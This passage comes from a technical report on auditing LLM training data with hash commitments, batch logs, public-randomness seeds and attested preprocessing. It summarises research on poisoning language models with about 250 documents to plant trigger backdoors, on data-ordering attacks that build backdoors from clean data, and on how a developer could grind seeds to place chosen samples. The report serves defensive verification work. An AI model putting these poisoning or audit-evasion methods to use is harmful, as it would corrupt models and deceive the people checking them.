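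In a Python program, code that runs later can replace functions loaded earlier, so a loader could pass its measurement at launch and then have its logging function swapped for another. Liu and Sharma record two measurements, one of their compiled program and one of the running Python code, and watch for changes to the state the two share. They call this protection best-effort. A developer who wants stronger evidence could put the logging code in a separate compiled program, where Python code cannot change it.

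Even without a trustworthy program hash, a log commits the developer to one detailed account of the data loaded. If a former employee later produces a batch that contradicts the log, the developer cannot change the entry without being detected. That may deter some developers from falsifying the log, but it is much weaker than evidence that the log was accurate when the program recorded it.

### Asking whether and when a sample was used

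Imagine that a publisher suspects a developer of training on one of its novels. Because the leaves are salted, the publisher needs the developer, or a regulator who holds the salts, to look for the text in the corpus. If the novel is there, the inquiry takes three steps:

1. The developer supplies the inclusion proof, which ties the text to a position in the tree, such as 1,204,338.
2. The regulator searches the log for that index and notes every step at which it occurs.
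3. The regulator checks that the log leads to the chain value in an accepted quote.

The Merkle root alone can help prove that the novel was in the committed corpus, but not whether or how often the developer trained on it, which can matter to both sides. The developer may have stopped training halfway through the corpus, before reaching the novel, or may have repeated high-quality text, so that the novel entered four batches.

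Showing that a committed sample was never used requires searching the entire log, since any missing entry might contain it. Xu and colleagues' ledger can record an entry after every step or only at chosen checkpoints. Checkpoint entries alone could confirm some uses of a document but could never rule out others.

For frequent queries, Liu and Sharma's leaderboard stores the hashes of the training data in a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally gives false positives but never false negatives. Only positive results therefore need checking against the full record.

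Knowing the step also helps the verifier investigate the model. If a suspicious document entered the batch at step 500,000, the verifier can test the checkpoints just before and after that step instead of testing all of them.

If the leaves contain the source of each sample, a verifier can also use the log to check claims about the mixture. Before training, the developers of Daedalus-150M decided that the differences between each source's intended and actual share should add up to no more than 10 percentage points. According to *Daedalus-150M*, the total was 10.42, and the smaller snapshot used after the interruption had raised it from 9.94. No source was off by more than 0.24 points. The developers reported this miss, but a verifier with the log could have calculated it without relying on their honesty. For developers who want to keep the log secret, Akgül and colleagues describe a cryptographic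 proof that the selected samples stayed within a quota for each category in every epoch, without revealing which samples were selected.

### Inspecting samples at random

Questions about a particular novel only help those who know what to look for. Other verifiers can open random positions, as in the earlier example, where 60 draws were enough because novels made up 5 percent of the corpus. In general, if a share *p* of the samples is forbidden and the verifier draws *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

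1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The verifier needs roughly 3/*p* draws to reach 95 percent. Corpus size matters only through *p*, so 3,000 draws are as informative about a billion samples as about a million with the same forbidden share. The next table applies the formula to the corpus of 1.83 billion samples.

| Forbidden samples | Share | Chance of a find with 3,000 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
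| 1.83 million | 0.1% | 95% | 3,000 |
| 183,000 | 0.01% | 26% | 30,000 |
| 18,300 | 0.001% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 250 | 0.000014% | 0.04% | 21.8 million |

The verifier must choose which positions to check after the developer has fixed the root and the log. Otherwise, the developer could keep forbidden samples out of those positions. Even 3,000 draws of 8,192 tokens each contain about 25 million tokens, so a verifier would probably have a language model read them first and flag the doubtful ones for closer review.

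Whether the verifier draws samples from the corpus or from the log also affects its chance of finding forbidden ones. A developer could commit to twice as many samples as it intends to use and fill the unused half with harmless text. If 0.1 percent of the samples it trains on are forbidden, they make up only 0.05 percent of the corpus, and 3,000 draws from the corpus would find one with a probability of 78 percent instead of 95. Drawing from the log prevents this dilution, because the log lists only samples that entered a batch. It also makes a forbidden sample that entered four batches four times as likely to be drawn as one that entered a single batch, which is appropriate if the verifier cares about what the model was trained on.

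Random inspection is therefore well suited to checking claims about large amounts of data, such as the claim that a corpus contains no substantial amount of pirated text. The last row of the table is more worrying, because 250 documents can be enough to do harm.

### What 250 poisoned documents can do

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much malicious text an attacker has to get into a training corpus to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to attack.

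They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

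The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-weight model's training corpus.

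The number of poisoned samples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an already trained model. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack's success.

Applying the result to 15 trillion tokens is an extrapolation, since that is 58 times the largest corpus in the experiments. The behavior was also simple, since the model only had to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that stealing data is much more complex, and that the experiments do not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something like that. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows.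 In a second set of experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Later training can remove much of the effect of poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a different attack, an attempt to make models prefer one named entity over another by planting comments in public discussions. In a model with 65 million weights, poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points, and the increase fell to 7.4 points after fine-tuning. Poisoning 0.001 percent raised it by 3.0 points, which fell to 1.8. The larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, kept less than 15 percent of the original effect after fine-tuning.

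Random inspection is still impractical despite these uncertainties. If each of the 250 documents fell within a single sample, a verifier would have to read about 1.2 percent of the large corpus for a 95 percent chance of finding one. If an automated filter could recognize the documents, it would be better to run it on the whole corpus before training. A filter might detect random gibberish, but a careful attacker would choose text that looks ordinary.

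The root and the log become useful once someone has discovered the trigger by other means. The verifier can then search the committed corpus for every sample that contains the trigger and read each sample's source from its leaf. The log adds the steps at which the model trained on these samples and how many were in the same batch. In the language-switching experiments, the attack needed more poisoned samples when they made up a larger part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behavior. If so, two runs on the same poisoned corpus could produce backdoors of different strength, depending on how the loader distributed the samples.

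## Shuffling and the choice of sample order

Two runs on the same samples can produce different models, because each update starts from the weights left by earlier batches. A Merkle root fixes the samples but not the order in which a run uses them. That order usually comes from a shuffle, in which a pseudorandom generator turns a seed into a permutation of the sample positions. Whoever controls the seed therefore has some influence over the model, even if every sample in the corpus would pass inspection.

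### Why order changes the weights

As an example, suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which starts at 0, and trains on two samples with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of the loss is *w* − 1 for sample A and 4(*w* + 1) for sample B.

- With A first, the weight moves to 0.1. The gradient for B is then 4.4, and the weight ends at −0.34.
- With B first, the weight moves to −0.4. The gradient for A is then −1.4, and the weight ends at −0.26.

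Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, use a formula that separates what depends on order from what doesn't. After one pass through *N* batches with losses *L*₁ to *L*_N, the weights are approximately

*w*₁ − *η* Σ ∇*L*ⱼ(*w*₁) + *η*² Σ ∇²*L*ⱼ(*w*₁) ∇*L*ₖ(*w*₁),

where the last sum runs over all pairs in which batch *k* comes before batch *j*. The first sum is the same in any order. The last one multiplies the gradient of each earlier batch by the curvature (the second derivatives) of each later one, so it changes with the order. In the example, the first sum moves the weight to −0.3, and the last adds −0.04 or +0.04. Since the last sum is multiplied by *η*², order matters more at high learning rates. The order of samples within one batch hardly matters, because the program averages their gradients.

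The effect of sample order is measurable in language models. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used three versions of each of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The versions of each model differed in how the developers had shuffled the last 50 billion tokens, about 1 percent of pretraining. The researchers generated text with one version and compared how probable that text was under all three. With 640 tokens of text from the larger model, the median p-value was 0.0014, meaning that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The results varied widely between trials, and they show that the versions differ but not whether any of them is worse.

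### Attacks that change only the order

Shumailov and colleagues tested how much harm an attacker could do by changing only the order of the training data. Their attacker sits between the dataset and the training code and needs no access to the real model. During the first epoch, the attacker passes on the data in random order, keeps a copy and trains a small surrogate model on the same batches. From the second epoch on, the attacker ranks the data by the surrogate's loss and delivers it in a harmful order, such as from lowest to highest loss.

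The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for two datasets of small images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and one of news articles (AGNews). The ranges cover four harmful sample orders, all with batches of 32 samples.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Whole batches in a harmful order | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Samples moved between batches | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |

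The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. When the attacker moved images between batches, the best checkpoint came from the first epoch, before the reordering began. Accuracy then fell to about the level of random guessing. In another test, the attacker used a harmful order in only the tenth epoch, and accuracy was still 3 percentage points lower at the hundredth.

Reordering whole batches did much less damage when the attacker had to work with freshly drawn batches in every epoch. It then lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100, but moving samples between batches was still destructive.

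An attacker can create a backdoor using only clean data, which is the most troubling result for a verifier. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of images with a trigger would produce, draws 300 random batches of ordinary images, and uses the one with the most similar gradient. After a few such batches, a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the attacker's chosen label to 91 percent of test images with a flag-like trigger, versus about 10 percent for a normal network. This attack required access to the network. With only a surrogate network, it succeeded on 49 to 68 percent of images, depending on the batch size. A second trigger, nine white lines that altered just as much of the image, worked on at most 34 percent.

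A verifier who opened every leaf of the hash tree would find nothing wrong with the data in any of these attacks. But the backdoor would leave traces in a batch log, because the attacker has to repeat some images or leave others out. Pure reordering uses each sample once per epoch, so to detect it the verifier needs to know which order the loader should have followed.

Shumailov and colleagues list the disk, the storage manager and the sampling software among the places where an attacker could intervene. If inclusion proofs cover the index, the loader rejects any sample other than the one it requested, which removes the disk and the storage manager from this list. The sampling software and its seed remain, and the developer controls both.

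It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. The networks were small, most runs lasted dozens of epochs, and the attacks needed a high enough learning rate (0.1 in the main experiments). Later, more modest evidence on language models includes the traces of order in OLMo 2 and Souly and colleagues' finding that the concentration of poisoned samples in a batch affects a backdoor. Both are reasons not to leave the order entirely to the developer, although neither is an ordering attack on a large model.

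### Where seeds come from

Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Common training software does little to help. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, compared how widely used libraries choose their seeds and found no common policy:

- PyTorch on Linux takes its default seed from the operating system's random source. If the program does not record the seed, nobody can recompute the order.
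- JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, requires users to supply a seed. A developer can try many seeds and keep the most convenient one.
- Keras, a library that runs on top of others, uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default. A developer who knows the seed in advance can arrange the corpus to suit the resulting order before committing to it.

The order also depends on the random number generator, so the seed alone does not determine it. PyTorch uses different algorithms on the CPU and GPU, and the same seed can give two different orders.

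Prabhu and colleagues focus mainly on outsiders who predict or manipulate a seed, and their tool, RNGGuard, replaces insecure random functions while a program runs. A verifier has to guard against the developer instead, so the seed has to be unpredictable until the developer has committed to the corpus, and anyone should be able to check it afterwards.

### A seed computed from the corpus

The seed that Choi and colleagues derive from the dataset has this form:

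*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *s*_rand)

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the samples, ∘ joins strings end to end, and *s*_rand is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. Public generators then turn *s* into the order of the samples and the model's initial weights.

Changing one bit of a sample changes its hash, and therefore the seed *s*. The new seed has no useful relation to the old one, so the generator produces an unrelated permutation. For example, correcting a typo in one article reshuffles all the other articles too.

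The scheme is meant to stop a developer from faking a finished model's training history. Suppose the developer trained on pirated novels and wants to present a different corpus that appears to lead to the same weights. If the developer knows the weights at some step and which samples come next, it can design samples whose gradients push the weights toward those of the finished model. When the seed is derived from the corpus, each designed sample changes the order and the initial weights, so the developer no longer knows when the sample will be used or what the weights will be at that point. Choi and colleagues concede that this would not stop samples that produce a chosen gradient whatever the weights are, but they know of no way to make such samples.

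In a footnote, they suggest computing the seed from the root *R* of a hash tree, as *s* = *H*(*R* ∘ *s*_rand), so that the developer can reveal only the data the verifier needs. For the corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the verifier can then recompute the seed from the 32-byte root and *s*_rand, instead of needing 59 GB of hashes.

### What 4.3 billion tries can achieve

Choi and colleagues include *s*_rand so that a developer can run several experiments on the same data. But it also lets the developer compute the sample order for each of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values before training and choose the order it prefers.

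Suppose the developer wants *k* particular samples to fall in the first 1 percent of training. In a large corpus, a random order puts each of them there with probability 0.01, and all of them with probability 0.01^*k*. Multiplying this by the 2³² possible seeds gives the expected number of suitable seeds.

| Chosen samples | Chance per seed | Suitable seeds expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
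| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 4,295 | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 43 | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.43 | 35% |
| 6 | 10⁻¹² | 0.004 | 0.4% |

The developer can thus place four chosen samples, and with some luck five. At one microsecond per try, the search would take 72 minutes on one processor core. That speed requires a permutation the loader can compute one position at a time. A conventional shuffle takes much longer for 1.83 billion positions, though it would still be quick for a small fine-tuning dataset.

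The search can place more samples if the goal is less demanding. A novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 16 samples of 8,192 tokens. The chance that all 16 fall in the first quarter of training is (1/4)¹⁶, or 1 in 2³², so the search has a 63 percent chance of success. A developer might want the novel to appear early because models remember data seen late in training better than data seen early, as Kuditipudi and colleagues found. With 250 poisoned documents, one per sample, the search could move their average position from the middle of the run to about 61 percent of the way through.

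These gains are small. The attacks in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments require control over the positions of thousands of samples, which no such search can provide. The scheme therefore prevents wholesale reordering but still lets the developer place a few samples.

Removing *s*_rand would not solve the problem, because the developer can also vary the corpus. Adding a space to one article changes the root. With salted leaves, the developer can change the root without changing the data, by choosing a new salt for one sample. Recomputing the root then takes about 4 microseconds, so one core can try 250,000 roots per second, and the search is no longer limited to 2³² roots. A million core-hours would cover 900 trillion roots, but this would place only seven samples in the first 1 percent, since each additional sample multiplies the work by 100.

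### Public randomness after the commitment

A better remedy is to choose the seed with a random number that nobody knows until the developer has published the root:

1. The developer records the root *R*, the sample count and a name for the planned run in a public log.
2. At a time fixed in advance, a public source releases a random number *ρ*.
3. The loader computes *s* = *H*(*R* ‖ *ρ* ‖ run name) and derives the order from it.

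The developer can no longer search for a favorable sample order, because changing the corpus after step 2 would require a new entry and a new random number. It could still register many roots beforehand and use the most convenient one. But with 100 registered roots, the chance of getting two chosen samples into the first 1 percent of the order is about 1 percent, and anyone who reads the log would see the 100 entries. The first entry has to include the run name, because otherwise the developer could vary the name to search for an order, as it could with *s*_rand.

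If there is only one verifier, the random number in the batch log's start record can serve as *ρ*, provided the verifier chooses it after the developer has published the root. Other parties would then have to trust that the verifier did not help the developer. A public source of randomness avoids this problem. The loader could also draw a random seed inside the TEE, but the operator could restart the virtual machine until the order was favorable.

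In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) use public randomness in this way. In their protocol, ZkAudit, the trainer commits to each sample separately, sorts the commitments and publishes them. A source of timestamped, verified random bits then determines the order in which the trainer uses the samples. For each update, the trainer also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs.

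These proofs are too slow for large models. Proving an update on one image for a small image-recognition network took 48 seconds at the lowest numerical precision tested and 328 seconds at the highest. Checking a proof took 10 milliseconds. An attested loader can use the same seed without such proofs, since its attestation quote identifies the program that shuffled the data.

ZkAudit also has a variant that takes its random bits from the root of a hash tree instead of from public randomness. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that this is secure if the hash function's outputs are random. However, a trainer who dislikes the resulting bits can alter a commitment and try again, as with a seed computed from the corpus alone.

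| Source of the seed | How many orders the developer can choose from |
|---|---|
| Developer's choice | As many as it has time to test |
| Fixed value known in advance | Any order, by rearranging the corpus before committing |
| Hash of the corpus and a 32-bit number | 4.3 billion, and more by changing data or salts |
| Public randomness after the commitment | One for each registered root |

Some loaders shuffle only nearby samples, to save time on disk reads. Even with an unbiased seed, these loaders largely keep the order the developer gave the corpus. The seed therefore has to determine the order of the files as well as the order of the samples within them.

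### Recomputing the order and logging it

A batch log on its own is weak evidence that the order was random. The verifier can check the order for obvious patterns, such as all the articles from one newspaper coming at the end, but a developer who searched billions of shuffles for a convenient one would pass such a check.

Recomputing the order takes less storage, although the difference can be small. If the permutation has to be computed as a whole, its 1.83 billion four-byte positions take up 7.3 GB, the same as a log with four-byte indices. If it can be computed one position at a time, the verifier can find the planned step for a single sample almost instantly and compare it with the log entry.

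### Several epochs and a planned mixture

A run with several epochs needs a new order for each one. The loader can derive each epoch's seed from the original seed *s* as *s*ₑ = *H*(*s* ‖ *e*), where *e* is the epoch number, so the developer gets no further choice of order. Shumailov and colleagues' results show that forming new batches in every epoch also removes most of the damage from reordering whole batches. To check that every sample occurs exactly once per epoch, a verifier can go through the log and mark each index in a table with one bit per sample. This table takes up 229 MB for the large corpus.

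Most language models aren't trained equally on all their data. Suppose books make up 2 percent of the samples in a corpus, but the developer wants them to be 10 percent of training. In a run with as many draws as there are samples, the loader must use each book sample about five times and many samples from other sources less than once on average. One way to do this is to give each source its own shuffled list and use the seed to decide which list supplies the next sample. The root then has to commit to the source of each sample, and the measured configuration has to contain the planned shares.

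Akgül and colleagues express limits on a mixture as quotas for each epoch:

Σ *M e*ₜ ≤ *γ*, summed over the steps *t* in the epoch

The vector *e*ₜ has a 1 for each sample in the batch and a 0 for every other sample. The matrix *M* assigns samples to categories, and *γ* lists the highest number allowed in each category. Suppose article 2 in the four-article corpus is medical and the others are general news, with a limit of one medical and three general articles per epoch. The batches [2, 0] and [3, 1] together contain one medical and three general articles, which is within the limits. If the second batch were [2, 1], the medical count would be two and the proof would fail.

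Their experiments adapted language models by training a small set of added weights, with quotas that included 600 medical, 900 financial and 1,800 safety-related samples per epoch. They found no violations. But the quotas are upper limits, so a developer could satisfy the safety quota by using no safety data. A promise to include such data needs a lower limit too. The quotas also apply to whole epochs, so the loader could put all 600 medical samples in the last few batches. Setting a limit for every 1,000 steps would prevent that.

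The quotas also work with Akgül and colleagues' private sampling, in which the trainer hides both the seed and the indices. Proving a step then took 17.9 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds for public sampling. In a test, an adversary who tried to guess from the proofs whether a sample was in a hidden batch did no better than chance.

Outsiders cannot replay private sampling, so Akgül and colleagues suggest mixing private and public sampling, for example by making every tenth epoch public. Private sampling also lets the trainer search for a convenient secret seed, just as with *s*_rand, unless the trainer commits to the seed before training. The trainer could instead commit to a secret number first and then hash it together with a public random number, which would keep the order secret without letting the trainer choose it.

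An attested loader can enforce quotas with little more than a counter for each category. It can refuse a sample that would exceed a limit and record the totals in the log. In both designs, the developer assigns the category labels, so a verifier has to check them by opening samples.

### Keeping the order when the number of machines changes

In the earlier example with eight samples, the loader repeated some samples and skipped others when the run moved from two machines to four, because it divided the shuffled list among the machines before forming batches. Forming the batches first prevents this. With a batch size of four, the first batch is always 0, 1, 2, 3 and the second is 4, 5, 6, 7. Two machines take two samples each from a batch, and four machines take one each. If the run stops after the first batch and resumes on four machines, the second batch is still 4, 5, 6, 7.

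MosaicML's StreamingDataset, an open-source loader for data in cloud storage, is designed to keep the sample order the same when the number of GPUs changes. Grain, Google's data loader for JAX, is designed to produce a reproducible order and to resume from a saved position. A verifier should still test a resumed run on a different number of machines, since a run that is reproducible on one configuration is not guaranteed to produce the same batches on another.

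With this kind of loader, the verifier needs only the seed, batch size and step number to recompute a batch. The log must still record any change in batch size, because the change alters every later batch.

### Selection by the model's current loss

If the loader selects samples by the model's current loss, a seed cannot determine the batches, and only a log can capture them. The log does not show whether the order was meant to help training or harm it, because an honest loader and an attacker may both sort samples by loss. Shumailov and colleagues took their harmful sample orders from research on curriculum learning and core-set selection, which rank or filter samples to make training more effective.

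Such a selection can be easier to check if the batch log also contains the scores. In the earlier example, the loader kept the 2,048 samples with the highest loss out of 4,096 candidates. If a public seed determines the candidates, the verifier can recompute them, so the loader has to log only their scores. At four bytes each, the scores take up 16,384 bytes per step, as much as the indices of the selected samples. Over 894,000 steps, the log would grow from about 15 GB to 30 GB.

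The verifier can then confirm, without running the model, that the samples selected at every step had the highest recorded scores. To check the scores at a given step, it has to load a checkpoint and compute the candidates' losses. Small numerical differences between machines may change which of two nearly equal candidates ranks higher, so the verifier should allow for mismatches near the cutoff.

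### Pythia and OLMo

Some developers already publish the order of their data. EleutherAI has released the exact order of the training data for its Pythia language models, and Choi and colleagues used it to test whether models reveal which data they saw most recently. Kuditipudi and colleagues worked with ordered data for Pythia and several generations of OLMo. They thank two colleagues for help in reconstructing the OLMo training data, which suggests that obtaining it took some effort. No hardware attested that the Pythia or OLMo runs had followed the published order.

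Kuditipudi and colleagues' main test can partly make up for this. They measure the probability a model assigns to each text in a sample of its supposed training data, then calculate whether this probability rises with the step at which the text appeared. If the developer shuffled the data randomly and the model comes from a different run, there should be no correlation. For models from the same run, the correlation was small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but clear over enough text. The test also worked on more than 40 models that other people had adapted from Pythia and OLMo, with a p-value of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

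The traces can survive much further training. In the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the order of the first epoch was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens (p < 10⁻¹⁰). The test required 64 million tokens of text.

The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of a widely used model. The name and description of pythia-2.8b-deduped say that it trained on a version of the Pile, a large text collection, with duplicates removed by EleutherAI. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it had trained on the version with duplicates. Researchers had been using this model to study how training unfolds, so a wrong order could have affected their results. With an enforced root, the loader would have stopped at the first sample that differed from the committed version, and the mistake would have wasted a few minutes.

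This kind of statistical test is useful for models that are already public, because it needs no special hardware and no cooperation beyond access to the data order. It can distinguish two complete orders, but a correlation of 0.01 over a million text fragments would barely change if the developer replaced a few hundred samples. The p-values also assume that the developer shuffled at random. If the developer chose the order, only a seed from public randomness could justify that assumption.

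## Tokenization, packing and augmentation

Once the verifier has recomputed the order, it knows which samples belong in a batch, but the batch contains transformed versions of the samples the developer committed to. For text, a program may normalize the characters before a tokenizer converts the document to token numbers. The loader then joins the document to others, cuts the result into sequences and adds masks that mark which tokens count. Images are decoded, cropped, resized and perhaps randomly flipped. The verifier therefore needs a way to trace each batch back to the leaves of the hash tree.

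Tokenization turns each document into a separate list of tokens. Packing then combines tokens from several documents into sequences of a fixed length.

### A document of 10,000 tokens

Suppose each leaf holds one document and the model trains on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Document A has 10,000 tokens. It fills the first sequence and puts its last 1,808 tokens in the second, which leaves 6,384 places for other documents. The loader fills those with document B, which has 5,000 tokens, and the first 1,384 tokens of document C, which has 3,000. To connect sequences with leaves, the log has to keep this map:

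| Sequence | Places in the sequence | Document | Tokens of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–8,192 | A | 1–8,192 |
| 1 | 1–1,808 | A | 8,193–10,000 |
| 1 | 1,809–6,808 | B | 1–5,000 |
| 1 | 6,809–8,192 | C | 1–1,384 |
| 2 | 1–1,616 | C | 1,385–3,000 |

The example leaves out end-of-text tokens and the extra token that serves as the last target. Without the map, the publisher of C could not tell from a log entry that lists sequence 1 that its text was in the batch.

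NVIDIA's *datasets package*, documentation for the training library Megatron Core, describes a compact form of this map. The loader keeps three arrays. The document index lists the documents in shuffled order, the sample index gives the starting point of each sequence, and the shuffle index gives the order in which the model sees the sequences. For the example, the sample index begins with the rows (0, 0), (0, 8,192) and (2, 1,384). The first number is a place in the document index and the second is the number of tokens to skip in that document. To fetch a sequence, the loader takes three steps:

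1. Look up the sequence's number *j* in the shuffle index.
2. Read rows *j* and *j* + 1 of the sample index, which mark where the sequence starts and ends.
3. Use the document index to find the documents between those two points, and join their tokens.

The sample index for 1.83 billion sequences takes up 22 GB at 12 bytes per row, compared with about 15 GB for the indices in the batch log. A verifier who knows the seed, the packing program and the length of every document can recompute the sample index.

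The document index spans several epochs at once. In NVIDIA's example, five documents and three epochs give a list of 15 entries that begins 8, 8, 9, 6, 7, 5, so document 8 appears twice before any other document appears. A verifier who expects each document once per epoch would raise a false alarm, and should instead check that each document appears three times in the complete list.

To save time, one process builds the three arrays and stores them, and the other processes load the stored copies. If these copies are on the operator's disk, the loader has to check them just as it checks samples. Otherwise the operator could move the boundaries in the sample index so that training skips the last thousand tokens of certain documents, even though every document the loader reads still passes its inclusion proof. The log's start record can hold a hash of the arrays to prevent this.

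### Neighbors in the same sequence

Packing also affects which text the model can use to make its predictions. Language models use a mechanism called attention to predict each token from the tokens before it. In sequence 1, the model may therefore use documents A and B when it predicts the tokens of C, unless a mask blocks attention between documents.

*Regret Pre-training* (2026) gives a rule for building such a mask. If the pieces in a sequence have lengths *d*₁ to *d*_K, place *i* belongs to piece *k* when

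*d*₁ + … + *d*ₖ₋₁ < *i* ≤ *d*₁ + … + *d*ₖ.

The three pieces in sequence 1 are 1,808, 5,000 and 1,384 tokens long, so position 1,809 is in the second piece, document B. The mask blocks attention between positions in different pieces.

Many developers don't mask attention between documents packed into the same sequence. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), models process over 95 percent of their pretraining tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer, and at that stage the mask usually doesn't separate neighboring documents. Llama 3's developers found that separating them had little effect in standard pretraining but was important for later training on very long sequences. DeepSeek-V3's developers packed documents without separating them.

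Other results suggest that a document's neighbors do matter. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper about models trained on health records, cites one study in which restricting attention to a single document improved later performance, and another in which packing related documents together worked better than packing them at random. Two runs could use the same documents equally often and still produce different models. A log that lists the documents in each batch but not their positions and neighbors would not show how the runs differed.

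A document's neighbors in a packed sequence can also change during a run. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) regrouped documents at the start of every epoch so that the model would not memorize particular sequences. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, describes using a deterministic rule to change the cut points for long documents each epoch. With such a rule, the log needs only the seed and the epoch number. Without one, it needs a separate map for each epoch.

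### Text or tokens in the leaves

A developer can commit to the raw text and run all transformations inside the attested loader. Or it can tokenize and pack the text first, commit to the finished sequences, and provide a separate attestation linking them to the raw text's Merkle root. The table compares the two designs for 15 trillion tokens, assuming an average document of 1,000 tokens.

| | Raw text in the leaves | Finished sequences in the leaves |
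|---|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 15 billion | 1.83 billion |
| Leaf hashes | 480 GB | 59 GB |
| Evidence about the transformations | The loader's measurement | A separate quote |
| Work during training | Tokenization and packing | Reading only |
| New tokenizer | Same root | New root and new quote |
| New packing in each epoch | Possible | One root for each packing |
| Checking a publisher's text | Compare the text directly | Tokenize it and use the map |

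The first design needs no second quote, and an inspector can read a leaf without the developer's software. Its main problem is that the loader can't plan the sequences until it knows each document's token count, so it has to either tokenize the entire corpus before the first batch or give up shuffling the finished sequences. The loader also can't start tokenizing in the middle of a document, because the tokenizer may divide the text differently there. To get the last 1,808 tokens of document A, it has to tokenize A from the beginning or store the tokens from an earlier pass.

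Processing time is a weaker objection. If one core tokenizes a million tokens per second, a pass through the corpus takes about 4,200 core-hours, which is little compute compared with training.

The developer can avoid most of these problems by tokenizing each document once, leaving the packing to the loader, and building two trees. Leaf *i* of the first tree holds the text of document *i*, and leaf *i* of the second holds its tokens. Megatron Core's loader suits this arrangement because its lowest layer stores documents and its upper layers form the sequences. If the tokenizing program also removes duplicates or unwanted documents, it should put an empty leaf in the second tree for each one so that the two trees' numbering still matches.

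If a document's text and tokens are committed under the same number, a verifier can test the tokenization without relying on a TEE. It picks random positions, asks the developer to open both leaves at each one, tokenizes the text and compares the result with the committed tokens. If 5 percent of the documents were wrong, 60 draws would have about a 95 percent chance of finding a mismatch. The TEE's attestation is still necessary for rare mismatches, such as a few hundred altered documents among 15 billion.

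### Attested preprocessing and its cost

The separate quote has to show that a known program turned one dataset into the other. Chantasantitam and colleagues define attested preprocessing in these terms:

- Input: a dataset *D*
- Output: a dataset *D*_pre
- Property: *D*_pre = PreProc(*D*)
- Measurements: *h*_D(*D*), *h*_D(*D*_pre) and, if the program used a GPU, the GPU's own attestation

PreProc is the preprocessing program, and *h*_D is an ordinary hash for a dataset in memory or PAL\*M's multiset hash for one on disk. The quote also covers the software image of the virtual machine. The verifier then compares *h*_D(*D*_pre) with the dataset hash in the quote from the training run. If they match, the two quotes connect the raw text with the trained model.

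The prototype preprocessed one percent of BookCorpus with eight parallel workers. With the data in memory, the reported overhead was 0.44 percent. With the data on disk, the job took 379 seconds with measurement and 236 without, a reported overhead of 38 percent. For the BookCorpus statistics mentioned earlier, the reported overhead was 43 percent. These overheads are again shares of the total time. The 38 and 43 percent figures correspond to increases of 60 and 74 percent over the unmeasured jobs.

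Preprocessing took 4.09 milliseconds per record, and the multiset hash added another 2.57. The developer needs to do this work only once and can reuse the quote for every model trained on the same output.

The overhead also depends on the choice of hash. Preprocessing doesn't need a multiset hash, because the program can read the corpus from start to finish. It can copy each document into protected memory, hash the text, tokenize that same copy and hash the tokens, building both Merkle trees as it goes. At one gigabyte per second, with four bytes of text and four bytes of tokenized output per token, the hashing takes about 33 core-hours for 15 trillion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 4,200 core-hours for tokenization. A multiset hash would take about 10,700 core-hours for 15 billion documents, more than twice as long as tokenization.

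### Why the tokenizer needs its own hash

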